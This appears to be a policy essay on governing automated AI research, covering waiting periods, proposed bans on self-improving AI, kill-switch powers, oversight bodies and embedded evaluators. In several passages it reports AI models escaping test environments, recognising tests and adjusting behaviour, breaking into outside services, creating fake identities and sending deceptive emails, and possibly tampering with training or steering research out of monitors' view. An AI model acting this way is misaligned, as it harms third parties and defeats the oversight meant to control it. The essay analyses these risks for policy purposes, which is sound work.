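Anthropic's rule covers research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so whether it applies depends on the purpose of the work. Many ordinary tasks are borderline. An engineer might ask the new model to repair the cluster that will train its successor, or a safety team might have it write a grading system that also makes the next model better at mathematics. An outsider who saw only the code would struggle to tell what the author intended it for.

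The simplest solution is to delay nearly all internal use of a new model, whatever the purpose. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, forum user annawang (2026) proposes that a company use a new model internally only for safety testing until a set number of days after it files the model's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so the company couldn't later swap in a different version. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. It would apply once any version of a model was substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early to deal with a specific incident.

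An auditor could enforce this rule without judging anyone's intent, because any use other than testing would break it. But accountants and lawyers would also have to wait, although their work has nothing to do with training, and security staff would lose a tool they can use under Anthropic's version. A clear rule seems worth the inconvenience of a 10-day wait, but a 90-day wait would be much harder to justify.

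SB 27 takes a middle course by listing what the largest developers could do with a new model during the wait: train it further, evaluate it, serve it to customers, and use it for safety and security. They could not use it to automate frontier AI research, or use its output to "materially improve" their model designs or training processes. The wait would run from the last change to the model's weights, so each further change would restart it.

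Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, think the definition is good but somewhat vague. They also find two ways around the wait. It covers only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and training is becoming efficient enough that a new model below that threshold could outperform the older, larger ones a company would otherwise have to use. Start-ups could also buy access to a developer's newest model, use it for AI research immediately, and pass the results back to the developer.

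Lawmakers could close the first gap by covering any model that a very large developer uses for AI research, whatever its training compute. They could narrow the second by applying the wait to research that a developer pays for or later acquires. The exception for safety work needs a limit too. If the new model produces a grading system or a dataset during the wait, the developer should not be able to use it to train the model's successor until the wait ends.

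## Should fully automated AI development be banned?

Once a waiting period ends, a company can use its new model to build the next one with as little human involvement as it likes. Some politicians and campaigners want to ban this, at least until somebody can show that it is safe. They differ over what to ban and when the ban should end.

### The proposals

In September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, warned of a "civilizational extinction risk" from AI and described a bill to address it, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026) reported in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* that the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency approved the activity.

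A new federal agency would license model training and deployment, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report to it. Employees would face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards, logging, containment or kill switches, or for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. Companies would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

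Khanna doesn't appear to have introduced the bill. His office's *Press Releases* page, which runs to November 24, announces a child care bill in mid-November but not this one. California may act sooner. State senator Jerry McNerney has proposed temporarily pausing development of recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026).

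The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, asks for a looser restriction. In *We must pressure AI companies*, its policy director, Brakel (2026), urged countries on September 28 to press companies to "immediately limit" recursive self-improvement until researchers have made it safe. Brakel also wanted governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China, and to refuse to shield AI companies from liability.

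Brakel was responding to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the president of Finland's office published on September 21. By the next day, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had backed it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Neither the United States nor China was on the published list. The leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but they didn't ask for a ban. They called for:

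- companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation
- governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents
- UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

An AI system that built its successor with nobody in charge would violate the leaders' principle, but a company could do the requested testing and still build such a system. Brakel asked for a limit on building these systems, which the leaders had not included.

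The two proposed limits would also end under different conditions. Khanna's depends on a political event, so Congress could create an agency that approves self-improvement before anyone has solved the technical problem. Brakel's would last until researchers achieve a scientific result, but the statement doesn't say who would decide when they have. A workable law would need both a safety test and someone to apply it.

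### Is the argument for a ban sound?

Supporters of a ban argue that nobody can yet show that an AI successor built without human involvement is safe, and that the harm from an unsafe one may be irreversible. They can add that a ban is easier to write than a graded limit.

#### Nobody can show that it is safe

Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish the models companies use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour to suit them. If an AI system built its successor and then ran tests like these, a pass would provide very little evidence that the successor was aligned.

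But nobody can prove that models built with human help are safe either. OpenAI's staff were still running its research when its models escaped in July. So the argument also depends on the claim that removing the remaining people makes the danger worse. Pistillo and colleagues give a plausible reason for this, which is that an agent setting the research agenda could steer a company towards designs that are hard to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste time and computing power. A person choosing the agenda would at least have a chance to notice these problems.

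How much human involvement helps depends on what the people do. Anthropic's staff read no more than about one in a million transcripts of agent activity, so a law that only required some human involvement might provide little protection. Pistillo and colleagues argue that loss of control could happen before anyone fully automates AI development, and call for more transparency rather than a ban.

#### The harm may be irreversible

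In an Associated Press article carried by Fortune, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". His concern is that research accelerates as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. Pistillo and colleagues add that each misaligned model could pass its faults to a more capable successor.

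A company can lift a ban later, whereas nobody can undo an extinction. That favours caution, but it doesn't settle how much. Roughly, a ban is worth having if:

*r* × *L* > *B*

Here *r* is the amount by which a ban lowers the chance of catastrophe, *L* is the loss from a catastrophe, and *B* is the value of the benefits the ban delays. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent without a ban, and a ban gives researchers time to halve it, so *r* is 0.005. The ban is then worthwhile if a catastrophe would be more than 200 times as bad as the delay. If developers abroad continue and the ban lowers the chance by only a tenth as much, a catastrophe would have to be more than 2,000 times as bad.

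Someone who expects extinction will think the loss is large enough in either case. But however large the loss, the argument would fail if *r* were very small or negative, and there is little evidence for *r*. OpenAI was still able to shut down its escaped models, and there is no public case of a model corrupting its successor.

It also matters when harm becomes irreversible. A company can delete a dangerous model that has never left a sealed test environment, but it may not be able to undo the damage once the model has copied itself elsewhere or shaped several later models. The case for forbidding AI systems to put their successors into use is therefore stronger than the case for forbidding them to train successors.

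#### A ban is easier to state

Graded limits need numbers, which lawmakers have trouble choosing. California's SB 27, for example, would cap research computing but leaves the percentage blank. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the state's emergency services office would review the cap every quarter. A ban on AI building its own successor would need neither a percentage nor a quarterly review.

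A ban on fully automated AI development avoids the argument about how much automation is too much, but it needs to define which activities count as building a successor, and that definition would also be disputed.

### What would a ban catch?

Consider three systems at the same company:

- **The script tuner.** An engineer asks an agent to make a training script run faster and goes home. Overnight the agent tries 50 versions, and in the morning the engineer reviews the best one and adopts it.
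- **The experimenter.** Researchers give a group of agents a goal and a way to measure success. The agents form hypotheses, design experiments and run them for weeks, then people decide what to do with the results.
- **The successor-builder.** An AI system decides what the next model should be like, trains it, tests it and puts it to work inside the company. Nobody approves any of this.

Most people who want a ban have the successor-builder in mind. The wording decides whether they ban the other two as well.

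A ban on recursive self-improvement would cover all three if the term is defined loosely, but only the one that builds its successor if it is defined strictly. A company could avoid the strict version of the ban by having an employee click "approve" once.

Khanna's wording, as Stan reports it, falls somewhere in between. It clearly covers the successor-builder. The script tuner improves the process that will make its own successor, but only once and at a person's request, so it's unclear whether it is "recursively" improving itself. The experimenter is even harder to classify, since its findings might go into the next model or into a paper. The wording also refers to models that improve *themselves*, so a company could have one model train a second, have the second train the next version of the first, and argue that neither had improved itself. The law should therefore restrict what a developer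 does, regardless of which model does the work.

The clause about models that change their own containment or shutdown controls is much clearer, because a company can log every change to those controls. But the reported penalties apply to employees who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. If a model turned off its own logging, it isn't clear that anyone would have committed a crime. Making the developer responsible for preventing such changes would cover that case.

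*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban AI based on its capabilities, regardless of how it was developed. The permanent ban would cover AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator was running. The superintelligence ban alone would let a weak model train and deploy its successor, but could make a strong model illegal even if people had written all its code. A court might well find that today's best models already meet the bill's definition of superintelligence.

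| What the law forbids | Script tuner | Experimenter | Successor-builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI to improve AI | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Models that recursively improve themselves (Khanna) | Unclear | Unclear | Banned |
| AI research with no human direction or approval | Allowed | Allowed | Banned, until someone clicks "approve" |
| Superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | Depends on the model's ability | Depends on the model's ability | Depends on the model's ability |
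| Letting AI authorise a large training run or put a new model to use | Allowed | Allowed, if its runs are small | Banned |

The last definition seems the best. A developer could not start a large training run, or use the resulting model even internally, unless a named person had approved it and could explain the decision to an auditor. This would not affect the script tuner and would allow most of what the experimenter does. However, lawmakers would again have to set a numerical threshold, because they would need to define a "large" run. That undercuts the claim that a ban is simpler, though they would need only one threshold, and a mistake about it would matter less than a mistake about whether to ban the experimenter.

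This narrow ban would be easier to introduce now than in a few years. No company has announced that it runs a successor-builder, so a ban would disrupt very little today. Pistillo and colleagues report that companies expect to hand over the whole process in 2027 or 2028. By then they will have built their research around it, and a ban would disrupt much more of their work.

### Emergency powers as a narrower alternative

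A government could instead leave automated research legal and keep the power to stop a system that goes wrong. Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, compares this to the power to order contaminated food off the shelves or recall unsafe cars. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running, or shut it down entirely. The companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

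The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that such an incident had occurred. The bill covers four kinds:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
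- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but would have to obey in the meantime. The request would fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, but Anthropic spends that much on computing in a few hours, so the fine alone might not deter a company that thought it was about to win the AI race.

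Unlike a ban, these powers would not stop a company from deliberately having an AI system train and deploy its successor. That would not count as an incident, and the Secretary could step in only if the system also hid something, resisted shutdown, did serious damage or pursued an unintended goal. The bill is therefore useful only once someone has noticed that such a system has gone wrong.

The bill also may not cover models that a company keeps to itself. It applies to companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. A laboratory that sells nothing therefore isn't covered. If a company does sell a model, its unreleased models could be covered too, because one clause refers to "a covered technology of such covered entity". But the company could argue that the duties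 apply only to the system it sells. Congress should state that they also apply to its unreleased models.

The bill also excludes incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) or other structured testing, which could matter even more. Focal News reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the July escape, alleging that the company failed to secure and monitor testing of its models. OpenAI could argue that the escape happened during structured testing and so doesn't count as an incident. The exclusion should end as soon as a model gets out of the test environment.

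The bill's main weakness is that it relies on waiting for an incident, when its purpose is to prevent a disaster. Elsewhere the bill directs officials to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model down or returning to an earlier version, when there is evidence of a "credible risk". Congress could let the Secretary order those milder measures on the same evidence and keep full shutdowns for incidents. Officials would still need to know what was happening inside the company, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that officials currently lack the visibility to act on emergency powers.

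Computer Weekly reports that British MPs have backed an amendment that would let the government turn off data centres as well as AI models in a dire emergency. Turning off a data centre would stop an internal model however the law defined it, but it would also stop everything else running there.

A narrow ban and emergency powers would work well together. The ban would keep a person responsible for each new model, and the emergency powers would apply when that person made a mistake.

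### Objections to a ban

**It wouldn't bind other countries.** An American ban could give foreign developers time to catch up, which would make *r* small or even negative. Khanna's bill asks the administration to pursue enforceable agreements and targeted export controls, and Sanders and Casar also want international agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. These are aims, and Brakel's request for investment in verification hardware suggests that the means to verify such agreements aren't ready. Supporters can reply that the companies Khanna names (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI) are all American or American-owned, so a national ban would still cover much of frontier development. The objection is strong against a ban that stops most automated research for years, but much weaker against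 the narrow version, because having a person approve each large training run needn't take long.

**It would stop safety research.** This objection is decisive against a broad ban. The Claude agents in Anthropic's supervision experiment were a real example of the experimenter, and they were doing safety research. A ban that covered them would also undermine Brakel's condition for ending the limit, because it would slow the research needed to make self-improvement safe. Lawmakers could exempt safety research, but that research often makes models more capable too. The narrow ban needs no such exemption because it doesn't cover the experimenter.

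**It would encourage companies to hide the work.** Anthropic now publishes the share of its research that AI leads. If a high share could lead to prosecution, the company would have a reason to stop publishing it, or to describe its agents as less independent than they are. Either would make it harder to track self-improvement, which is the aim of another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Khanna's auditors would partly address this because they would see the work directly. The criminal penalties could make the problem worse if they applied to accidents, because an engineer who switched off a log by mistake would have good reason to hide it. The law should therefore punish only deliberate acts and protect anyone who promptly reports an error.

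## Who can check what happens inside the companies?

Rules on reporting, waiting periods and human approval work only if someone outside the company can check whether it follows them. This job falls to a few public bodies, most of which can't demand to see an unreleased model, and to small research organisations that the companies have chosen to let in.

### What the public bodies can do

The leading developers are mostly American, so the obvious inspector is the US Commerce Department's centre for AI testing. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST, the standards agency that houses it, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). According to its NIST home page, it is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

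The latest renaming happened between early August 2026, when IFP still used the old name, and November 8, when the Associated Press used the new one. The likely cause is an order President Trump signed on September 29. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the order told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage.

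CAISI has no power to compel companies. It tests models under voluntary agreements and concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as NIST's examples of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Those examples don't include automated research, whose dangers may be hard to demonstrate early. CAISI is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so it might hesitate to announce that an American company no longer understands its own research.

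The centre is also very small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has had no permanent head since July. One director, a former Anthropic employee, left after four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

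CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Both could happen, but even a better-funded centre would leave outsiders dependent on the companies' own accounts if it published nothing.

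The other public bodies have different weaknesses:

| Body | What it can compel | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Nothing | By voluntary agreement |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Nothing | By voluntary agreement |
| AI Office (EU) | Documents, access for testing, changes to a model or its withdrawal from the market, backed by fines | Unclear for models used only inside a company |
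| Office of Emergency Services and attorney general (California) | Reports required by SB 53; the attorney general can sue | None under SB 53 |

Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise and, according to the Associated Press comparison, about $80 million a year, but it depends on the goodwill of both the companies and Washington. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to give these models to the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

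The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. A company that refuses access can be fined. However, the Act is unclear about models used only inside a company, so the office's powers are least certain where automated research happens.

The companies are in California, but the state has no inspectors to send into them. SB 53 relies on the state to verify what companies disclose, and Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations able to check those disclosures. Until it does, the attorney general's best evidence will often come from accidents.

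### What $84 million would buy

In August, the IFP report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) urged Congress to give the American centre at least $84 million a year. IFP had earlier recommended the same budget and a staff of 184. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president, has suggested $50–100 million.

The IFP figures imply about $457,000 per employee, which presumably has to cover computing as well as pay. At that rate, the present $10 million would support about 22 people. The proposal would bring the American centre roughly level with Britain's. Last summer, Anthropic spent the equivalent of the full $84 million on computing and infrastructure every 19 hours. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

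Fist and colleagues care less about the centre's size than about its autonomy and what it can do. They want it to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official, and to be the government's main source of expertise on AI. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use its evaluations to manage cyber risks, for example, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would use them for biological ones. The staff would have four further jobs:

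- Some would work inside frontier companies, where they could see major research projects, internal deployments and how seriously managers take risk.
- Others would organise a group of outside evaluators and producers of test data.
- The centre would sign contracts with companies to support safety work, for instance by subsidising computing power for alignment teams or paying for better monitoring of models.
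- It would advise on export controls.

The first job matters most for automated research, because testing a finished model reveals little about who made the decisions that produced it. If a quarter of the 184 staff worked inside the five largest companies, each company would have about nine government observers.

An official who has spent a year persuading a company to accept a subsidised monitoring team will be reluctant to report that the team is failing. Congress could fund both the contracts and the observers, but it should keep the observers separate from the staff who award the contracts.

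Fist and colleagues call $84 million a minimum and think managing a coordinated response to automated research would take substantially more. That seems right, but money wouldn't solve the centre's most immediate problem, which is that it has no permanent director and no published findings. Without them, even a larger centre would struggle to win the trust that IFP considers essential.

### Washington's voluntary arrangements

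The Trump administration has tried to get access to frontier models without new legislation. In May 2026, the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated the agreements they had signed in 2024. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the agreements let the government test models before and after release.

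On June 2, President Trump gave the leading role to other agencies through Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed officials to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted that it doesn't compel companies to share anything.

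The administration presented the resulting review framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on August 4 but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported some of its terms. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define either condition. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be excluded. More than a month later, the White House still hadn't released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

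Both the agreements and the framework focus on the release of models. The administration reportedly asked for nearly finished models, by which time a developer may have been using early versions in its own research for months. Under one reported term, the model would be kept in a high-security environment during the review, and the company's employees would have limited access to it. If that stopped them from using the model for research, it would amount to a 30-day waiting period, twice as long as the one Anthropic later adopted. But nobody outside the meeting can confirm what the term requires, and a company can avoid it by not submitting the model.

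People who agree on little else criticized the secrecy. ARI, which wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook can't protect the public if only technology companies know what it contains. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Keeping the cyber tests themselves secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them. But that doesn't justify hiding the definition of a covered model or the rules on employees' access.

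#### The accord's four layers

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control and audit that the companies agreed to:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment. The company should also ensure that its models don't hack into other systems.
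2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

If a company's monitors miss agents that are tampering with a training run, the internal team in the second layer should discover that the monitors are faulty. The third layer should reveal the fault if the internal team doesn't find it, and the fourth should stop managers from ignoring the finding. The first layer begins during training, so the accord covers work that the August framework would miss.

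But all four layers report within the company. The accord doesn't provide for a regulator to receive the auditor's findings or decide who qualifies as an auditor, and it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The text is compatible with both views, since it says that writing the measures into law may eventually make sense.

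Ten days later, the administration took a firmer line on incidents, after Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government form during testing. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported that the White House would require AI companies to report security incidents. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) adds that companies must also fix the problems, and that officials described this as a national-security obligation. The officials' statement gave no penalties or means of enforcement, so a company that missed an incident, or preferred not to report it, would have little to fear unless somebody else found out.

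### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. They can read internal discussions, question researchers and follow a project as it develops, so the company has less control over what they notice.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have this kind of access. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

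OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

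Anthropic has given one organisation broad access, whereas OpenAI has divided the work among four. With four assessors, it is less likely that all of them will share a blind spot or become too friendly with the company. But if each sees only its own part of the company, all four could miss a problem that runs from training data through to internal deployment. A request to delay a report on a model's behaviour also matters more here than in most fields. If the report came out three months late, the model might already have helped to train its successor.

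METR took no fee for its autumn assessment of Anthropic. Working without fees removes one reason to please the company, but an evaluator must then raise its money elsewhere, and few organisations can raise enough.

Comparing METR with bank examiners is useful mainly for showing how they differ. Bank examiners work for the government and have a legal right to see a bank's records. Banks pay for much of this supervision through compulsory fees, but they can't choose or dismiss their examiners. METR has none of these protections. It does have the advantage of being able to tell the public what it thinks, while bank examiners must generally keep their findings confidential.

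The amount of work AI agents do inside a company is a problem for any inspector. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August, or about 5,000 for each of METR's six people. The evaluators can't supervise that work directly, but they can test whether the company's own monitoring catches what it should and look closely at a few important decisions.

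### What METR's assessment showed

METR's November report on whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated is the best test so far of how much an invited evaluator can achieve. METR published it quickly, one week after finishing nearly three months of work inside the company. METR also showed some independence by saying publicly that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration, even though METR relied on Anthropic for continued access.

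The weaknesses came from the terms, which let Anthropic redact so much of the key evidence that readers had to trust METR's judgement on the points they most needed to check. Anthropic's reasonable concern about helping its rivals was a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from governments.

The abandoned check on how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety is more worrying than the redactions. An evaluator knows what was redacted and can allow for it in the conclusions, but because Anthropic ended this inquiry early, nobody outside the company learned the answer.

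Two changes to the terms would help. The evaluator should be able to give an unredacted report to a public authority, even if the public sees a shorter one. Once the two sides have agreed on the scope, the company should have to give a written reason, which the evaluator can publish, before narrowing it. Anthropic's October promise to keep redactions narrow may improve matters, but the next METR report will be better evidence of whether it does.

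### Can employees talk to the evaluators?

An embedded evaluator learns a lot by talking to researchers. Logs might show that an agent chose an experiment, but a researcher can tell the evaluator that nobody on the team understood why.

On October 9, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

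The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Companies need to protect secrets such as their training methods, and people who work on safety aren't entitled to share them freely. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the case could make evaluators less effective. Other employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs and that at least one of them connects this with METR. Employees who can't tell which conversations are safe will probably tell evaluators less, and the evaluators may never find out what they missed.

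OpenAI signed its agreement with METR about a month later. Agreements of this kind should specify exactly what employees may discuss and protect anything they say in good faith within those limits. If the company believes an employee has disclosed too much, it can ask the evaluator to keep the information confidential, which does less damage than dismissing the employee.

California's SB 53 protects eligible employees who take serious concerns to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to people with the relevant authority inside the company, but it doesn't list outside evaluators. The state could add evaluators it has approved, which would also give companies some assurance about who was receiving their secrets.

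### Inspectors, auditors or embedded nonprofits?

Three kinds of organisation could do the checking on a permanent basis:

| Model | Expertise | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors | Limited by public pay and turnover | From companies, yes; from politicians, less so | Slow to set up, but can demand answers once they have legal powers |
| Licensed private auditors | Can pay for specialists, though few exist | Weak if the company chooses and pays them | Could grow quickly if a law created demand |
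| Embedded nonprofits | Strong, but spread thin | No need to earn fees, but dependent on the company for access | Fast where the company cooperates |

#### Government inspectors

Only a government can compel a company to allow an inspection. It can also hold classified information, compare several companies' secrets and act on what it finds. Fist and colleagues argue that only accountable political leaders have the legitimacy to move resources across the industry.

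The weakness is that politicians can interfere, as the past year at CAISSI suggests. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Fortune that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". That would help more with secrecy than with political pressure, since CAISSI is itself part of a civilian department.

Hiring is also difficult, because the people who understand frontier research can earn far more by doing it. People also move between government and the companies. Of those who worked on Ziosi and colleagues' guide to California's law, one has since joined the state's emergency services office, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. A regulator has to recruit from the industry, but it can bar new inspectors from assessing a former employer for a year or two.

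#### Private auditors

Private firms could expand faster than a government agency, and Amodei's proposed law would let licensed outsiders share the testing. These firms are best suited to questions with a definite answer, such as whether a company's records of computing use are accurate. SB 27 would create such work by requiring independent verification of monthly compute reports.

An auditor that depends on a client's fees has a reason to overlook problems. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and both firms collapsed after Enron's fraud came out. Licensing auditors helps because a regulator can take the licence away. It would help more if the regulator assigned auditors and collected their fees from the industry, because a company could no longer reward a lenient auditor with repeat business.

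Outside testers can also cause accidents. Nolan reports that a configuration error by Irregular, a contractor, gave one of Meta's models internet access during a cybersecurity test. The model then broke into another company's service. In July, models being tested by Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body, took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off key safeguards. Licences should therefore set security standards for testers as well as rules about conflicts of interest.

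#### Embedded nonprofits

METR's work is good evidence that nonprofits can check AI companies expertly and quickly, and its public criticism of Anthropic shows that a reviewer can be frank about the company that invited it. But Anthropic chose METR, set the terms and could end its access, and the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to invite outside reviewers.

There are also too few of these organisations. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect what the public believes about two leading developers. Demand for its staff would grow if a law required every frontier company to host evaluators.

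#### Dividing the work

For automated research, the best arrangement would probably combine public, nonprofit and private oversight. A public agency would have the legal right of access, appoint the evaluators and pay them from a levy on frontier developers. Specialists from nonprofits would work inside the companies, because judging whether people still understand and direct the research takes time and expert knowledge. Private auditors would check the records. This would keep METR's expertise while taking away a company's power to choose its examiner or cut an inquiry short.

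In the United States, the agency would currently be CAISI, which has $10 million, no permanent head and no recent record of publishing its work. If it alone controlled the evaluators' findings, the White House could redact them instead of the company. The evaluators should therefore keep the right to publish their overall conclusions, and should send the full report to both the agency and the relevant committees of Congress. This would increase the risk of a leak, because more people would hold the companies' secrets, but it would prevent any single company or official from suppressing a warning.

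## Can the rules hold across rival companies and countries?

A rule that binds only one company can backfire. A developer that obeys a limit on automated research falls behind one that doesn't, and if the second developer is more careless, the limit may have made everyone less safe. According to IFP, each side adds to a shared danger by automating further but gains wealth or military power from it, so each is tempted to promise restraint and keep automating.

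Within one country, a law can solve most of this problem. If every American frontier developer has to wait 60 days, none of them falls behind the others, and IFP thinks the threat of legal action could enforce such a rule without any new technology. But American law has little power over developers abroad.

### How long does a lead last?

Suppose a country's best developer is *L* months ahead, meaning that its foreign rival needs *L* months at its present pace to reach the leader's current level. If a limit slows the leader to a fraction *p* of the rival's pace, the rival draws level after:

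time to catch up = *L* / (1 − *p*)

A leader that stops completely (*p* = 0) stays ahead for *L* months. If it continues at 80 percent of the rival's pace, its lead lasts five times as long.

Estimates of *L* differ a good deal. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match earlier scores by proprietary ones. On December 3, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. IFP, using historical trends, put it at about eight months for Chinese and open-weight models.

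| Size of the lead | Leader stops | Leader at half the rival's pace | Leader at 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (open-weight models, general benchmarks) | 3 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| 6.5 months (open-weight models, cybersecurity) | 6.5 months | 13 months | 33 months |
| 8 months (IFP's estimate for China) | 8 months | 16 months | 40 months |
| 24 months (roughly IFP's best case) | 2 years | 4 years | 10 years |

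Going by the first row, an American halt that began on December 3 would have used up the lead by March 6. Competition is therefore a very strong argument against a long ban in only one country.

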